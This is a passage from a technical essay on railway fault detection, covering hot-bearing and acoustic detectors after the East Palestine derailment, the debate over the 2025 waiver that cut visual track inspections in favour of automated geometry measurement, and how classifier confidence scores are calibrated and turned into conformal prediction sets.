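Together, the two changes more than double the chance of a useful alarm, but the detectors would still miss 40% of such bearings. Catching all of them with detectors 15 miles apart would require a threshold of about 120°F. The real chances of a useful alarm are probably lower than these estimates, because the heating usually speeds up towards the end and leaves less distance for an alarm. The chances would be much better for bearings that warm more slowly.

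An average spacing of 15 miles also permits gaps of 19 miles or more. A maximum of 15 miles would have required a detector near New Waterford, where the camera filmed the glowing bearing. Assuming a steady rise, the reading there would have been about 220°F eight minutes before the derailment. So closer detectors might well have prevented this accident, provided the reading didn't lag behind the true temperature again.

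### Following the temperature from one detector to the next

A railroad can also compare each reading with the bearing's own history. The first nine readings averaged 36°F above ambient, with a standard deviation of 9°F. The lowest two came in Cleveland, where the train was moving at about 20 mph. The Salem reading was 67°F above the average, more than seven standard deviations, so almost any rule for detecting sudden jumps would have flagged it.

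A rule that waits for a second high reading, such as TTCI's two-in-five rule, would not have caught the bearing in time. It would not have flagged the bearing at Salem, and the second hot reading came only at East Palestine, about a minute before the bearing failed. Such rules are better suited to bearings that warm over days or weeks, and a railroad needs a separate rule for sudden jumps in temperature.

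A jump at one detector can also be a measurement error. The analyst can check this by looking at the readings for the other bearings on the train. If they all jumped at Salem, the detector or its ambient temperature reading is probably wrong, but if only one did, the bearing is the more likely cause. This check takes seconds and could be automated, whereas waiting for the next detector took 39 minutes.

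Temperature readings could not have given much more than 41 minutes of warning, because the reading at Sebring was normal. That is enough time to stop a train but not to take it to a workshop. The common trend rule that the large railroads adopted after the derailment can make better use of the readings, but earlier warning of bearings that fail this quickly requires a different kind of sensor.

### Listening for damage before the bearing heats up

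Acoustic bearing detectors use trackside microphones to pick up the sound of damaged surfaces. A 36-inch wheel at 42 mph turns about 6.5 times a second. Each time a roller crosses a spall, it makes a small impact. The number of impacts per second depends on which ring has the damage:

outer ring: *N* × *f*/2 × (1 − *r*)

inner ring: *N* × *f*/2 × (1 + *r*)

Here *N* is the number of rollers in a row, *f* is the number of turns per second, and *r* depends on the shape of the bearing, mainly the size of the rollers relative to the circle they run in. With illustrative values of 20 rollers and *r* = 0.12, a spall on the outer ring produces about 57 impacts a second and one on the inner ring about 73. Software can look for these rhythms among the train's other noises.

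The method's software often can't classify damage that is large or has spread to several surfaces, so it labeled some of the worst bearings "unknown" or gave them no label. Engineers called these bearings growlers, after the noise they made. In October 2005, TTCI introduced a separate growler alarm to find them.

Walker and colleagues then looked back at bearings that had failed. Railroads recorded 3,247 bearings as hot or seized between January and September 2006, but a third of them had not passed an acoustic detector in the previous year. The researchers kept 384 that had passed detectors at least 24 times. They removed those with records from one railroad that was already acting on acoustic alarms, because its repairs would have distorted the result, and were left with 92 bearings.

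Of the 92 failed bearings, about 45% had shown some acoustic defect in the year before they failed, and 12 (13%) had triggered the growler alarm. More than half had produced no alarm. The alarms were intermittent, and only 1% of the bearings triggered one on at least half their passes. The 13% probably understates how many failing bearings the growler alarm could catch, because for a bearing that failed in January 2006, the alarm had existed for only three of the previous 12 months.

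The 45% is harder to interpret because the study has no comparison group of healthy bearings. Acoustic detectors raised an alarm of some kind on about 1.5% of axle passes, or roughly 0.75% of bearing passes, since each axle has two bearings. If those alarms were random, about one bearing in six would have at least one alarm over 24 passes. The growler alarm occurred on only 0.05% of axle passes, so about 0.6% of bearings would have one by chance. The 13% is a strong signal by comparison, though the growler alarm still misses most failures.

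Acoustic detectors also found far more defects than the workshops could handle, about 8,200 new ones a month, and about 660 new growlers. Railroads recorded about 4,360 hot or seized bearings a year. If the 92 bearings were typical, about 570 of those failures would have followed a growler alarm. With some 7,900 new growlers a year, only about 7% of growlers would lead to a recorded failure within a year, compared with about 2% of all acoustic alarms.

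Many of the other 93% of bearings were probably damaged, and some would have failed if a railroad had not removed them, so these were not necessarily false alarms. Precision depends on whether the alarm is supposed to indicate damage or predict failure, and a supplier can quote high precision for detecting damage without showing that its alarm predicts failure.

Under the industry's 2007 rules, an acoustic detector qualified only if workshops opened at least 50 bearings it had flagged and found serious damage, such as two square inches of spalling on one running surface, in 90% of them. The remaining bearings had to have smaller internal defects. A detector that just passed, with 45 out of 50, could have a true precision from 78% to 97%. The test set no minimum for sensitivity, so a detector that flagged only a small number of very noisy bearings could pass.

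TTCI estimated that better acoustic detectors in more places could prevent up to 35% of the train stops caused by hot bearings. This figure is the combined share of spalling and water etching, the two kinds of damage it assumed a microphone could detect. The look-back found alarms on 45% of failed bearings, which suggests that other kinds of damage also make noise or that some of the alarms were coincidences.

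### Sensors on the car

A vibration sensor fixed to the wagon can check for the same rhythms even between detectors. On train 32N, nobody measured the bearing during the 39 minutes between Salem and East Palestine. A working sensor on the wagon could have taken readings throughout. It could also compare a bearing's vibration with past readings from months of similar running.

But each sensor covers only one bearing, or perhaps one bogie, so a railroad needs a great many sensors, each of which needs power and a radio link and can raise false alarms. If each sensor raised one false alarm every ten years, a train with 1,200 of them would have one about every three days. A railroad could tolerate that rate if staff responded by looking more closely at the data, but hardly if the train had to stop immediately each time.

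A fair test would run such sensors past ordinary trackside detectors and open some of the bearings that neither had flagged. The table leaves out Hitachi's vibration sensor because the reported results include neither a sensitivity nor a false-alarm rate. The figures for the other warnings come from different trains and periods, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Warning | Failures flagged | False alarms or alarm rate | Lead time |
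|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature spike, East Palestine | The one bearing involved | Not known | 41 minutes |
| Slow warming, Dutch passenger trains (Peters) | 6 of 11 | 1 in 262 train-years | 1 to 3 months |
| Any acoustic alarm (Walker and colleagues) | 45% of 92 | Alarms on about 1.5% of axle passes | Up to a year |
| Growler alarm (Walker and colleagues) | 13% of 92 | Alarms on about 0.05% of axle passes | Up to a year |

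The acoustic lead times are the least certain because the study counted any alarm in the year before a failure, so for some bearings the alarm may have come too late for a planned repair. Acoustic and temperature detectors are still useful together, because a railroad can send a noisy bearing to the workshop at a convenient time and use the hot-bearing alarm for bearings that deteriorate without detectable noise.

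### Voluntary standards and proposed rules

The Federal Railroad Administration did not regulate hot bearing or acoustic detectors at the time of its 2024 report. Railroads had developed the equipment themselves and decided where to put it and when it should raise an alarm. The NTSB called for more research and for rules on detectors. According to Fortune, its investigators wanted further study of the industry's view that 15 miles is the ideal spacing between detectors.

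In July 2024, the regulator issued a draft supplement to its nonbinding safety advisory, encouraging railroads to collect, analyse and respond to detector data, according to *Trains*. The Minnesota Department of Transportation's *Wayside Detector System Study* (2025), conducted under a 2024 state law, evaluates the use and performance of trackside detectors.

A rail safety bill introduced after the derailment failed to pass before the session ended in January 2025, according to Progressive Railroading's *Rail safety a top concern at House subcommittee hearing*. In May 2026, a Texas congressman proposed a new version as an amendment to a larger transport bill. *Amendment Offered by Mr. Nehls of Texas* (Nehls, 2026) includes a section on defect detection systems. It would also prohibit railroads from limiting the time that employees need to inspect a car, which would help preserve human inspection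 alongside automated detection.

Opponents of the proposal include a coalition of free-market groups, which wrote to legislators against it (Progressive Railroading, *Free market coalition authors letter against Railway Safety Act*). In July 2026 the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, urged senators to attach the Railway Safety Act either to the full transport bill or to a temporary extension of existing programmes. The next day Shelley Moore Capito, who chaired one of the Senate committees involved, said she was leaning against including it in an extension (Ogozalek and Marquette, 2026, *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language*). The Act had still not become law in late July 2026, and the 170°F threshold remained the railroads' own commitment.

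## Automated track measurement and the reduction of visual inspections

US railroads set their own alarm temperatures for bearings, but federal rules set how often they must inspect track. On busy main lines, a trained inspector must examine the track twice a week, usually from a hi-rail vehicle, a truck that can also run on rails. In December 2025 the Federal Railroad Administration allowed railroads to drop one of the two weekly inspections if they run a track geometry measurement system (TGMS) over the line every month. Several widely quoted statistics from the dispute over this change are easy to misread.

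### How the system measures track

A track geometry measurement system (TGMS) can have its own car and crew, or it can run unattended on a locomotive or wagon in an ordinary train. Lasers and cameras locate each rail, and motion sensors record the vehicle's own movements. A computer corrects for those movements and calculates the gauge, the difference in height between the two rails, and how far each rail dips, rises or bends sideways.

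To measure a dip, the computer draws an imaginary straight line, called a chord, between two points on the rail and calculates how far the rail lies above or below the middle of the line. If *h*(*x*) is the height of the rail *x* feet along a 62-foot chord, then

offset = *h*(31) − (*h*(0) + *h*(62))/2

If a rail is at its correct height at one end of a 62-foot chord, 0.4 inches too high at the other and 1.8 inches too low in the middle, the offset (the middle height minus the average of the two ends) is −2.0 inches. That is the federal limit for class 4 track, where freight trains can run at up to 60 mph. A ripple that repeats every 31 feet has the same height at all three points, so the 62-foot chord can't detect it, however deep it is. A 31-foot chord measures the ripple's full depth, which is one reason to use more than one chord length.

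According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Automatic Track Geometry Measurement System Technology Test Programs* (2021), a report to Congress, an unattended system measures gauge to within 0.04 inches (1 mm). An inspector on foot with good hand tools is more likely to measure it to within an eighth of an inch (3 mm), and one looking out of a moving truck sees only the larger deviations. A system on a full-size railcar also measures the track under load.

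Finally, the computer compares each measurement with the limit for that class of track and lists the places where the track exceeds it, which railroads call exceptions. Someone in an office reviews the list and sends it to the local track crew.

So a TGMS is mainly a measuring instrument. Railroads can also compare successive runs to predict how track will deteriorate, as in the forecasts described earlier. The industry presents these predictions as a main benefit, but the conditions for reducing inspections depend only on what the system measures on each run.

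### What the system cannot see

A TGMS detects a fault only once the fault has moved the rails. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Quantification of the Sensitivity of Two Prevalent Track Inspection Systems* (2017) describes a site where a drainage pipe under the track had apparently separated and water was washing away the ballast, the stones that support the ties. At least one inspector noticed the problem from a truck, but the TGMS missed it because the rails were still in position. A TGMS also tends to miss raised spikes and moderately rotten ties. It tends to miss rough rail surfaces too, because it filters out any unevenness shorter than about four or five feet.

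Switches are another large gap in automated inspection. The Reason Foundation's *Expanding automated track inspection can improve rail safety* (2025), a comment in favour of reducing inspections, reports that 60–80% of the non-geometry defects inspectors found during the industry's trials were in switches and other special trackwork that the machines can't inspect. The railroads' trade association accepts part of this in its fact sheet, *Enhancing Rail Safety Through Automated Track Inspections* (Association of American Railroads, 2025), which lists vegetation, switches and frogs (the castings where one rail crosses another) as best left to people.

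Norfolk Southern (2025) replied to these concerns in a comment to the regulator. It argued that rotten ties and weak ground eventually change the track geometry, and that x-ray equipment finds decay inside ties earlier. Washouts and fallen trees mostly follow storms, after which the rules already require a special inspection. The railroad also reported that its inspectors found no broken rails on their required inspections during an 18-month trial. The signalling system detected most of the few breaks that occurred, and other staff or equipment found the rest.

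The point about broken rails is persuasive, at least on lines with track circuits. The argument about ties is weaker, because by the time a bad tie shows up in the geometry, the track has already begun to move. Most of the other safeguards that Norfolk Southern relies on are not part of a TGMS, so a railroad without x-ray equipment couldn't make the same case.

Cameras could cover some of the gaps. BNSF, one of the largest US freight railroads, has a camera system called THOR that photographed 165,000 miles of track in a year and found 1,900 defects, according to Murphy (2026). But the regulator's conditions require only geometry measurement.

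### Inspectors and machines on the same track

The most direct comparison of the two methods is the 2017 study for the Federal Railroad Administration, which used one stretch of track in Virginia and another in Texas. At each site, four inspectors took turns riding over the track in a hi-rail vehicle and pressed a button wherever they saw a problem. A TGMS on a second hi-rail vehicle made four runs, and experienced reviewers removed the exceptions they judged to be errors. An independent consultant looked over the track before the runs, then spent two days at each site examining the places either method had flagged.

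| | Problems missed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 57% | 8% |
| TGMS with reviewers | 66% | 0.7% |

When the researchers accounted for both kinds of error, they found no overall difference in how well the inspectors and the TGMS detected problems. The inspectors did better on the broad category of anything that needed maintenance, and the TGMS did better on dangerous conditions that involved geometry. The two methods therefore complement each other, but each missed more than half of the problems.

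The test put both the inspectors and the machine at a disadvantage. Inspectors normally get out to look at anything suspicious, but the researchers asked them to stay in the truck. The TGMS vehicle was too light to load the track properly, and its alarms were set to the legal limits, so it was bound to miss some places that only needed maintenance. However, the consultant could count a problem as missed only if someone had noticed it, so the true miss rates may be higher. The consultant also examined places that the inspectors or the machine had already flagged, so the test was not blind.

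The researchers attribute the high miss rates partly to caution about false alarms. The reviewers' false-alarm rate was so low that the researchers suspected the reviewers had been trained to avoid false alarms and, as a result, rejected real defects.

### From the test programmes to the industry's petition

In September 2018 the Federal Railroad Administration allowed BNSF to test its unattended system on lines in Nebraska, South Dakota and Wyoming while gradually reducing visual inspections. BNSF had to reduce the number of geometry defects with no speed restriction in place from 6.95 per 100 miles to 5.0 and then 4.8 (Federal Railroad Administration, 2018). Five more large railroads began similar programmes over the next two years.

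The industry's main evidence comes from these trials. An analysis by MxV Rail, the trade association's research subsidiary, found that geometry defects on the test lines fell from 3.08 to 0.24 per 100 miles, as the Reason Foundation reports. Derailments caused by track on those main lines fell from 11 a year to three, and none of the three involved the kind of defect a TGMS is designed to detect.

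This is good evidence that measuring track more often, and repairing the problems found, improves its geometry. It is much weaker evidence that visual inspections can safely be reduced, because several railroads never inspected less often than the legal minimum during their trials (Federal Railroad Administration, 2025). The published summary also gives no comparison with similar lines that had neither change.

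Norfolk Southern cut visual inspections from twice a week to once a week after three months, and to twice a month after another three, on 1,042 miles of track between Norfolk, Virginia, and Portsmouth, Ohio. It ran its measuring system there at least three times a month throughout. Geometry defects fell from 0.11 per 100 miles to 0.04 and then 0.02. At three runs a month, those rates represent only about ten, four and eight defects. The track also had more time to benefit from the extra measurements in each later phase, so the fall can't be credited to the reduction in inspections.

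Norfolk Southern also reported that the share of defects found in switches and other special trackwork rose from 75% to 89%, and took this as a sign that inspectors had more time for them. But the share would also rise if inspectors found fewer defects elsewhere. Supporters of the change have treated both falls and rises in defect totals as favorable. The railroad cites the regulator's data showing that visual defects fell during its trial as evidence of better track, while the Reason Foundation cites a 39% rise in non-geometry defects found by inspectors across the pilots as evidence of better inspection. Either explanation could be right for its own data, but defect totals are weak evidence for the change if both a rise and a fall count as success.

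Progress toward fewer visual inspections then stalled. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) granted BNSF a waiver (a conditional exemption) for more of its network in 2021, but refused Norfolk Southern one in 2022. A working group of railroads, unions and officials met 11 times and closed in 2024 without agreement. That October, in *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections*, the FRA proposed requiring TGMS runs at least three times a year on most significant lines, while keeping every visual inspection. It wrote that a TGMS "is not a substitute for visual track inspections". The NTSB had taken the same view after an Amtrak train derailed on poor track at Joplin, Montana, in 2021, killing three people.

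The trade association asked for the reverse in April 2025. Its *TGMS Waiver Petition* (Gordon, 2025) proposed running a TGMS once a month and cutting visual inspections from roughly eight a month to two. The association argued that conditions a TGMS can't detect develop slowly enough for this to be safe. That is plausible for rotting ties but not for a washout or a bolt that breaks.

### The decision of 5 December 2025

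The regulator granted part of the request for five years and applied that part to all railroads, including commuter lines. It sorted defects by how much trains would have to slow down. Each track class has a maximum speed, and a defect is a geometry fault that puts the track below the standard for its current class. A severe defect, officially called a "multiclass drop", puts the track at least two classes lower. For example, class 4 track with a severe defect might meet only the standard for class 2, where the freight limit is 25 mph.

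| | Industry's petition | Regulator's decision |
|---|---|---|
| TGMS runs | Monthly | Monthly |
| Visual inspections | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Limit on defects per 100 miles tested | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Limit on severe defects per 100 miles tested | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Time to act on a defect | 72 hours after the run | 24 hours after notification |
| Time to act on a severe defect | 48 hours after the run | At once on notification |
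| Return to full visual inspection | After two months over a limit | From the next inspection week |

The Federal Railroad Administration chose weekly inspection because it was the most common frequency in the trials, and the agency wanted to see it work in wide use before considering even less frequent inspection. The agency will review the results after the first year.

Railroads must treat every exception as a defect unless a qualified reviewer finds that the data are wrong. For example, sensors can record the gap in a frog as a sudden widening of the gauge. Someone must then measure every remaining defect on site, and the railroad must report the measurement to the regulator. Meanwhile, the railroad must protect trains within the times in the table, for instance by restricting their speed.

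The regulator's 24-hour limit is less strict than it looks because it starts only after the reviewer has validated the data. The industry's proposed 72 hours would have started when the train measured the track. The decision requires a prompt review but sets no deadline for it, so if the review took three days, a railroad could comply and still act later than the industry's proposal would have allowed. The 2024 draft rule would have allowed one hour from detection.

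Halving the visual inspections also leaves faults in the track for longer. Suppose an inspector has a 43% chance of noticing a fault on each pass, as in the 2017 study, and each pass is independent. A fault would then go unnoticed for an average of 6.4 days with inspections every three and a half days, and 12.8 days with weekly inspections. The real delays are probably longer, because inspectors tend to miss the same faults repeatedly.

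A monthly TGMS run does not shorten that delay for a fault that leaves the rails in place. Even a perfect system running once a month would take 15 days on average to reach a geometry fault that appears suddenly. The machine's advantage is in detecting slow deterioration that inspectors can't yet see.

More frequent runs would narrow this gap. BNSF planned to increase its measurements tenfold from 400,000 miles a year by fitting equipment to dozens of locomotives, according to Trains' *BNSF rolls out locomotive-based track inspection system*. That would far exceed the monthly minimum, but the waiver doesn't require it.

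### What the defect limits measure

The limits of 2.0 and 0.1 defects per 100 miles apply to the condition of the track and do not test the accuracy of the system. A TGMS that detected nothing would report zero defects and meet both limits. If a line had 3.0 defects per 100 miles and the system found 60% of them, the railroad would report 1.8 and keep its reduced inspections.

How a railroad groups its lines also matters, because the limits apply to each group's average. BMWED, the union that represents track workers, reports that Union Pacific divided about 2,200 miles of track into ten groups, while BNSF divided about 24,000 miles into two territories. With one run a month, a typical Union Pacific group has about 220 miles tested, so a single severe defect puts it over the limit. A BNSF territory of 12,000 miles could have 11 or 12 severe defects and stay within the limit, even if they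 were all on one short stretch.

Other conditions test accuracy, but they reveal false alarms better than missed defects. The equipment must meet the technical standards for high-speed track, and the railroad must record whether it worked properly on each run. Field verification shows whether a reported defect is real and how far the machine's reading differs from a hand measurement. It doesn't cover exceptions that the office reviewer has rejected, so a real defect rejected by mistake doesn't have to be checked in the field.

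Railroads must also report the defects that inspectors find and their locations. If an inspector finds wide gauge a day after the machine passed and recorded nothing, the machine probably missed it. The best check on missed geometry defects is for the regulator to run its own measuring cars over the same track and compare the results, which the decision allows but does not require. The regulator can pause the waiver for a railroad whose TGMS proves inadequate or whose inspection reports differ significantly from those of federal inspectors.

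None of these conditions directly measures how many non-geometry faults go unnoticed because an inspector now comes half as often. A railroad could find out by keeping the second weekly inspection on a random sample of its lines and comparing the defects found, but the waiver doesn't require this.

### The claim of 4.54 defects against 0.01

According to a widely repeated comparison, automated inspection finds 4.54 defects per 100 miles and visual inspection finds 0.01. BNSF used these figures in its case to the regulator, according to an Associated Press story in The Gazette. The 4.54 figure comes from test lines where BNSF combined automated inspection with fewer visual inspections, so it doesn't measure automated inspection alone.

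The 0.01 figure probably comes from BNSF's counts of geometry defects, which appear in Trains' *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection*. Inspectors found 4,796 defects in 39.2 million miles of manual inspection, or 0.012 per 100 miles. Geometry cars covered 97% fewer miles and found 64,657, or about 5.5 per 100 miles.

The machines therefore found about 450 times as many defects per mile, but most of that ratio comes from the difference in mileage. On a hypothetical 100-mile line that develops 12 geometry defects a year, inspectors who covered the line twice a week would travel 10,400 miles a year. If they found all 12 defects, their rate would be 0.12 per 100 miles. A machine that covered the line three times a year and also found all 12 would have a rate of 4.0, more than 30 times higher, only because it made fewer trips.

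In BNSF's data, automated cars found 13.5 times as many geometry defects in total as visual inspections did, and the difference in mileage multiplies this by 33. The 13.5 is the fairer figure and still a large advantage. Trains reports that even the track workers' union agreed that the automated cars found more defects.

The comparison also counts only geometry defects, but 96% of the defects that inspectors found on the test lines before the trials were of other kinds. The Reason Foundation reports 422 geometry defects and 10,645 others.

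The same problem affects an older claim that machines find 200 defects for every one found by people. Gordon took it from a 2023 appeals court ruling, which attributed it to the regulator's findings about BNSF's trial. The Association of American Railroads fact sheet restated it as "200 times more defects than visual inspections", without mentioning that a TGMS looks only for geometry defects.

### The union's claim of 26%

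BMWED argues that automated inspection can detect only 26% of track defects and that only a person can detect the other 74%. Elsewhere on the same page, it describes the 74% as the share of defects "identified by human track inspectors" that the machines are not designed to detect. SMART-TD, a union that represents train crews, makes a third claim in *Fewer eyes mean more derailments*, that the machines miss 73% of the types of defect that inspectors catch.

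These are three different claims. The second doesn't fit the union's own numbers. In the records that BNSF and Union Pacific submitted before starting under the waiver, only about 2% of the defects found by inspectors were geometry defects, so the share outside the machines' scope would be closer to 98% than 74%. The 74% figure most likely came from a count of defect categories in the federal rules, as SMART-TD's wording suggests, but neither union shows the count.

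If so, 26% may fairly describe how much of the rulebook a TGMS covers. But it doesn't measure how much danger the system can detect, because counting categories gives overgrown vegetation the same weight as wide gauge, a leading track-related cause of derailments.

Railroads were always free to run as many TGMS inspections as they liked and needed permission only to do fewer visual ones. This is the unions' stronger argument, and it doesn't depend on a percentage. Jared Cassity of SMART-TD made it in FreightWaves' *Feds OK automation, say railroads can make fewer visual track safety checks*, adding that the real aim was to cut staff. Any benefit from extra measurement was therefore available without the waiver, so the case for the waiver has to rest on what railroads gain by doing fewer visual inspections.

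The railroads say that with fewer visual inspections, inspectors can spend more time on switches and known trouble spots, they are less exposed to trains, and the track has more room for traffic. Norfolk Southern calculated that one inspection truck at 15 mph takes up the space of 1.3 to 3 trains on a single-track line. These are real benefits, but only the extra time on switches and trouble spots would make up for inspectors finding other faults later, and the waiver doesn't require railroads to use the saved time that way.

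### The first months under the waiver

Union Pacific began using the waiver on 29 March 2026 and BNSF on 5 April. BNSF's northern territory was due to follow on 5 July. BMWED says it received confirmation that both railroads had cut visual inspections to once a week where the waiver was in force. CSX planned to do the same, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *US railroad CSX plans to reduce human track inspections following government waiver* (2026). That outlet campaigns against the cuts, so its account is weaker evidence than a notice from CSX would be.

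Both sides have published results that appear to favour them. The union BMWED gives its figures in its analysis of the railroads' initial submissions and in a June letter, *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026). Union Pacific gives its figures in *What Data Shows About Modern Track Inspections and Rail Safety* (2026), published in September.

| Data | All defects found by inspectors | Geometry defects found by inspectors | Defects found by TGMS |
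|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF, initial submission | 7,142 | 156 | 719 |
| Union Pacific, initial submission | 645 | 16 | 35 |
| Both railroads, first month | About 3,573 | Not given | About 454 |
| Union Pacific, from March | Over 2,100 | About 40 | Over 200 |

The union emphasises that inspectors found almost eight times as many defects as the machines in the first month, while Union Pacific points out that the machines found five times as many geometry defects as the inspectors, which is where the figure of about 40 comes from. Both can be true because inspectors mostly find other kinds of defect. Union Pacific adds that routine maintenance could safely deal with 96% of the defects inspectors found on the waiver routes. Most are therefore minor, but the other 4% presumably needed faster action.

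The severe defects in BNSF's submission are harder to reconcile with the industry's case. Inspectors found at least 42 severe geometry defects and the machines found ten, although geometry is what the machines measure best. Perhaps some of the 42 were in switches, developed between machine runs, or were on track that the machines hadn't covered. The union also reports that inspectors found defects days or weeks after a TGMS had passed. Checking whether the machine missed them or they formed later would require its measurements at those places. According to the union, neither railroad submitted the full measurements, so outsiders can't check.

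According to BMWED, in the first month BNSF also reported more than 1,000 miles that no TGMS had tested, and Union Pacific reported more than 100. Three Union Pacific routes exceeded the limit for severe defects, which should have returned them to twice-weekly inspection. Because the groups are small, this could mean as few as three severe defects.

In its letter, the union also mentions three derailments on Union Pacific's waiver territory in just over a month, but doesn't give their causes. Union Pacific said in September that it had recorded no track-caused derailments on those routes. The two statements can both be true, because equipment faults and operating errors also cause derailments, but the second relies on the railroad's own classification. A few months without a track-caused derailment on 2,200 miles is weak evidence either way, since such derailments are rare.

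It is also unclear how much Union Pacific has reduced its inspections. The company says it still inspects more often than the waiver requires, and that its coverage rose from 17,000 track miles in March to 29,000 in June. If those were all visual inspections of the 2,200 miles under the waiver, inspectors passed each place about three times a week in June, more often than the old rules required. In that case, the results would provide no evidence that inspecting less is safe. The Federal Railroad Administration had warned that data from a railroad that doesn't reduce visual inspections can't support reducing them.

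The evidence from Norfolk Southern's line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, has the same limitation. The union says the line came under the waiver on 2 August. Trains derailed just west of the city four times in 2026, twice before that date and twice after, on 11 August and 23 October. But Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) reports that the railroad said it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and was using the automated system only as a supplement. If so, reduced inspection can't explain any of the four derailments, and they aren't evidence against the waiver.

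Congress may end the experiment before the results are clear. The Secure Tracks Act, which senators Tammy Baldwin and Josh Hawley introduced alongside a House companion bill, would write twice-weekly visual inspection into law and keep automated measurement as a supplement.

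## How a model's confidence is measured and when it misleads

A machine-learning model usually produces a score between 0 and 1, which can't be checked with another instrument the way a temperature or track gauge reading can. Software often displays a score of 0.9 as "90% confidence". A railway that takes this literally will expect nine out of ten such alerts to be real faults, but it may find far fewer.

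### Why a score is not a probability

A fault classifier produces one number for each possible answer, such as "normal", "friction" or "obstacle". A final calculation makes these numbers positive and scales them to add up to 1, so they look like probabilities, but it doesn't tie them to how often the faults occur. Training raises the correct answer's score on past examples, and can keep raising it long after the model has learned to answer them correctly. According to *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026), deep neural networks and boosted decision trees are especially prone to giving probabilities that don't match the observed rates.

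The base rate affects the accuracy of the score, just as it affects precision. If a score of 0.9 is accurate for training data in which half the parts are faulty, the same score means only a 0.9% chance of a fault in service, where one part in 1,000 is faulty.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted event occurs. In a perfectly calibrated model, for every probability *p*,

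P(fault | stated probability = *p*) = *p*

To check a model's stated probabilities, engineers group inspected parts by probability and count the faults in each group. A reliability diagram plots each group's actual fault rate against its stated probability. The table shows a hypothetical test on 1,000 parts.

| Average stated probability | Parts examined | Faults found | Observed fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|
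| 5% | 700 | 14 | 2% |
| 30% | 150 | 27 | 18% |
| 60% | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% |

This model overstates the risk in every group. With only 50 parts in the last group, the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 82%, but 90% is outside that range.

The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two rates, weighted by the number of parts in each group. Here it is 6.9 percentage points, and the largest gap is 20 points. The average can hide large errors among the few parts with high scores, which are the ones the railway would mainly act on. If 99% of parts have low scores that are exactly right, and the other 1% have a stated probability of 90% but a fault rate of 40%, the expected calibration error is only half a percentage point.

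Engineers can correct the scores by fitting a curve that converts them into observed rates. They fit it to labelled cases the model did not train on. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), a study of a space launcher, describes two common methods. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a curve of any shape that never falls as the score rises. For the model in the table, such a curve would turn a stated 90% into about 70%.

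Calibration is meant to bring a model's scores closer to the actual probability of a fault, but the improvement can be small. *AI-Driven Predictive Maintenance with Environmental Context Integration for Connected Vehicles* (2026) applied Platt scaling to a road-vehicle model that gave mid-range probabilities that were too high. The model's Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a fault, 0 for none), fell only from 0.082 to 0.080. Platt scaling doesn't change how the model ranks parts by risk, so the model gets no better at telling faulty parts from sound ones, and the trade-off between false alarms and missed faults stays the same.

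If a model calculates its probabilities from a formula, the formula needs testing too. A University of Delaware team developed a track index for the Federal Railroad Administration (2026) that includes the probability of each geometry measurement exceeding its safety limit. The calculation assumes that the measurements follow a bell curve in several dimensions. On a bell curve, a value has a 0.13% chance of being more than three standard deviations above the average. The chance is 0.7%, about five times higher, on a Laplace distribution with the same spread but more extreme values. This difference would be hard to detect in ordinary track readings because it lies in the rare values near the limit.

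Even a well-calibrated model's confidence scores are reliable only as averages over groups of predictions. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) points out that such a model can give 70% to both an easy case and a hard one, so users can't tell from the score which prediction to trust. Railway researchers seldom measure calibration at all. The tally of performance measures in *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* doesn't include it.

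### Noisy readings and unfamiliar cases

A model's prediction can be uncertain because the reading is noisy. If rain and wheel noise drown out the rattle of a loose bolt, a tight joint and a loose one may produce the same recording, and more training examples won't make the two distinguishable. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. A better microphone or a second pass may reduce it.

The other cause is a lack of similar training examples, as when a model trained on passenger trains receives readings from a loaded ore wagon. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and it shrinks as the model is trained on more relevant data. *Real-Time Structural Health Monitoring with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) showed that epistemic uncertainty increased throughout the structure when the model was trained on fewer samples.

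A single confidence score doesn't show whether uncertainty comes from noisy data or from a lack of similar training examples, which is called epistemic uncertainty. A score of 0.5 may reflect a noisy reading of a familiar fault, while an unfamiliar reading can score 0.99 because the scores must add up to 1 across the categories the model was trained on. One way to look for epistemic uncertainty is to train many models on different samples of the data and compare their predictions. Similar predictions are weaker evidence than differing ones, since all the models may lack the same examples.

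Disagreement between models also doesn't reflect noise in the data. *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (2026) compared methods for predicting a range that should contain a steel sample's true strength 90% of the time. The range from a group of models contained it only 65% of the time because it left out the natural scatter between samples. A method called conformal prediction reached 92%, with ranges about twice as wide.

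### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a set of possible answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate. It works with any model. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) is the standard tutorial, and *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) describes the simplest version. For 99% coverage, it goes as follows:

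1. Train the model, and keep back 999 cases whose true condition is known. These are the calibration cases.
2. Run the model on each of them and calculate a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the model's output for the true answer. A high score means the model did badly on that case.
3. Sort the 999 scores from smallest to largest and take the 990th as the cut-off.
4. For a new case, calculate the same score for every possible answer, and output all the answers whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

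If the 990th score is 0.93, the set includes every answer for which the model's output is at least 0.07. For a switch movement with outputs of 0.62 for friction, 0.30 for an obstacle, 0.06 for a power fault and 0.02 for normal, the set is "friction or obstacle".

The rank comes from a formula. With *n* calibration cases and an accepted miss rate of *α*, the cut-off is the score with rank

*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up

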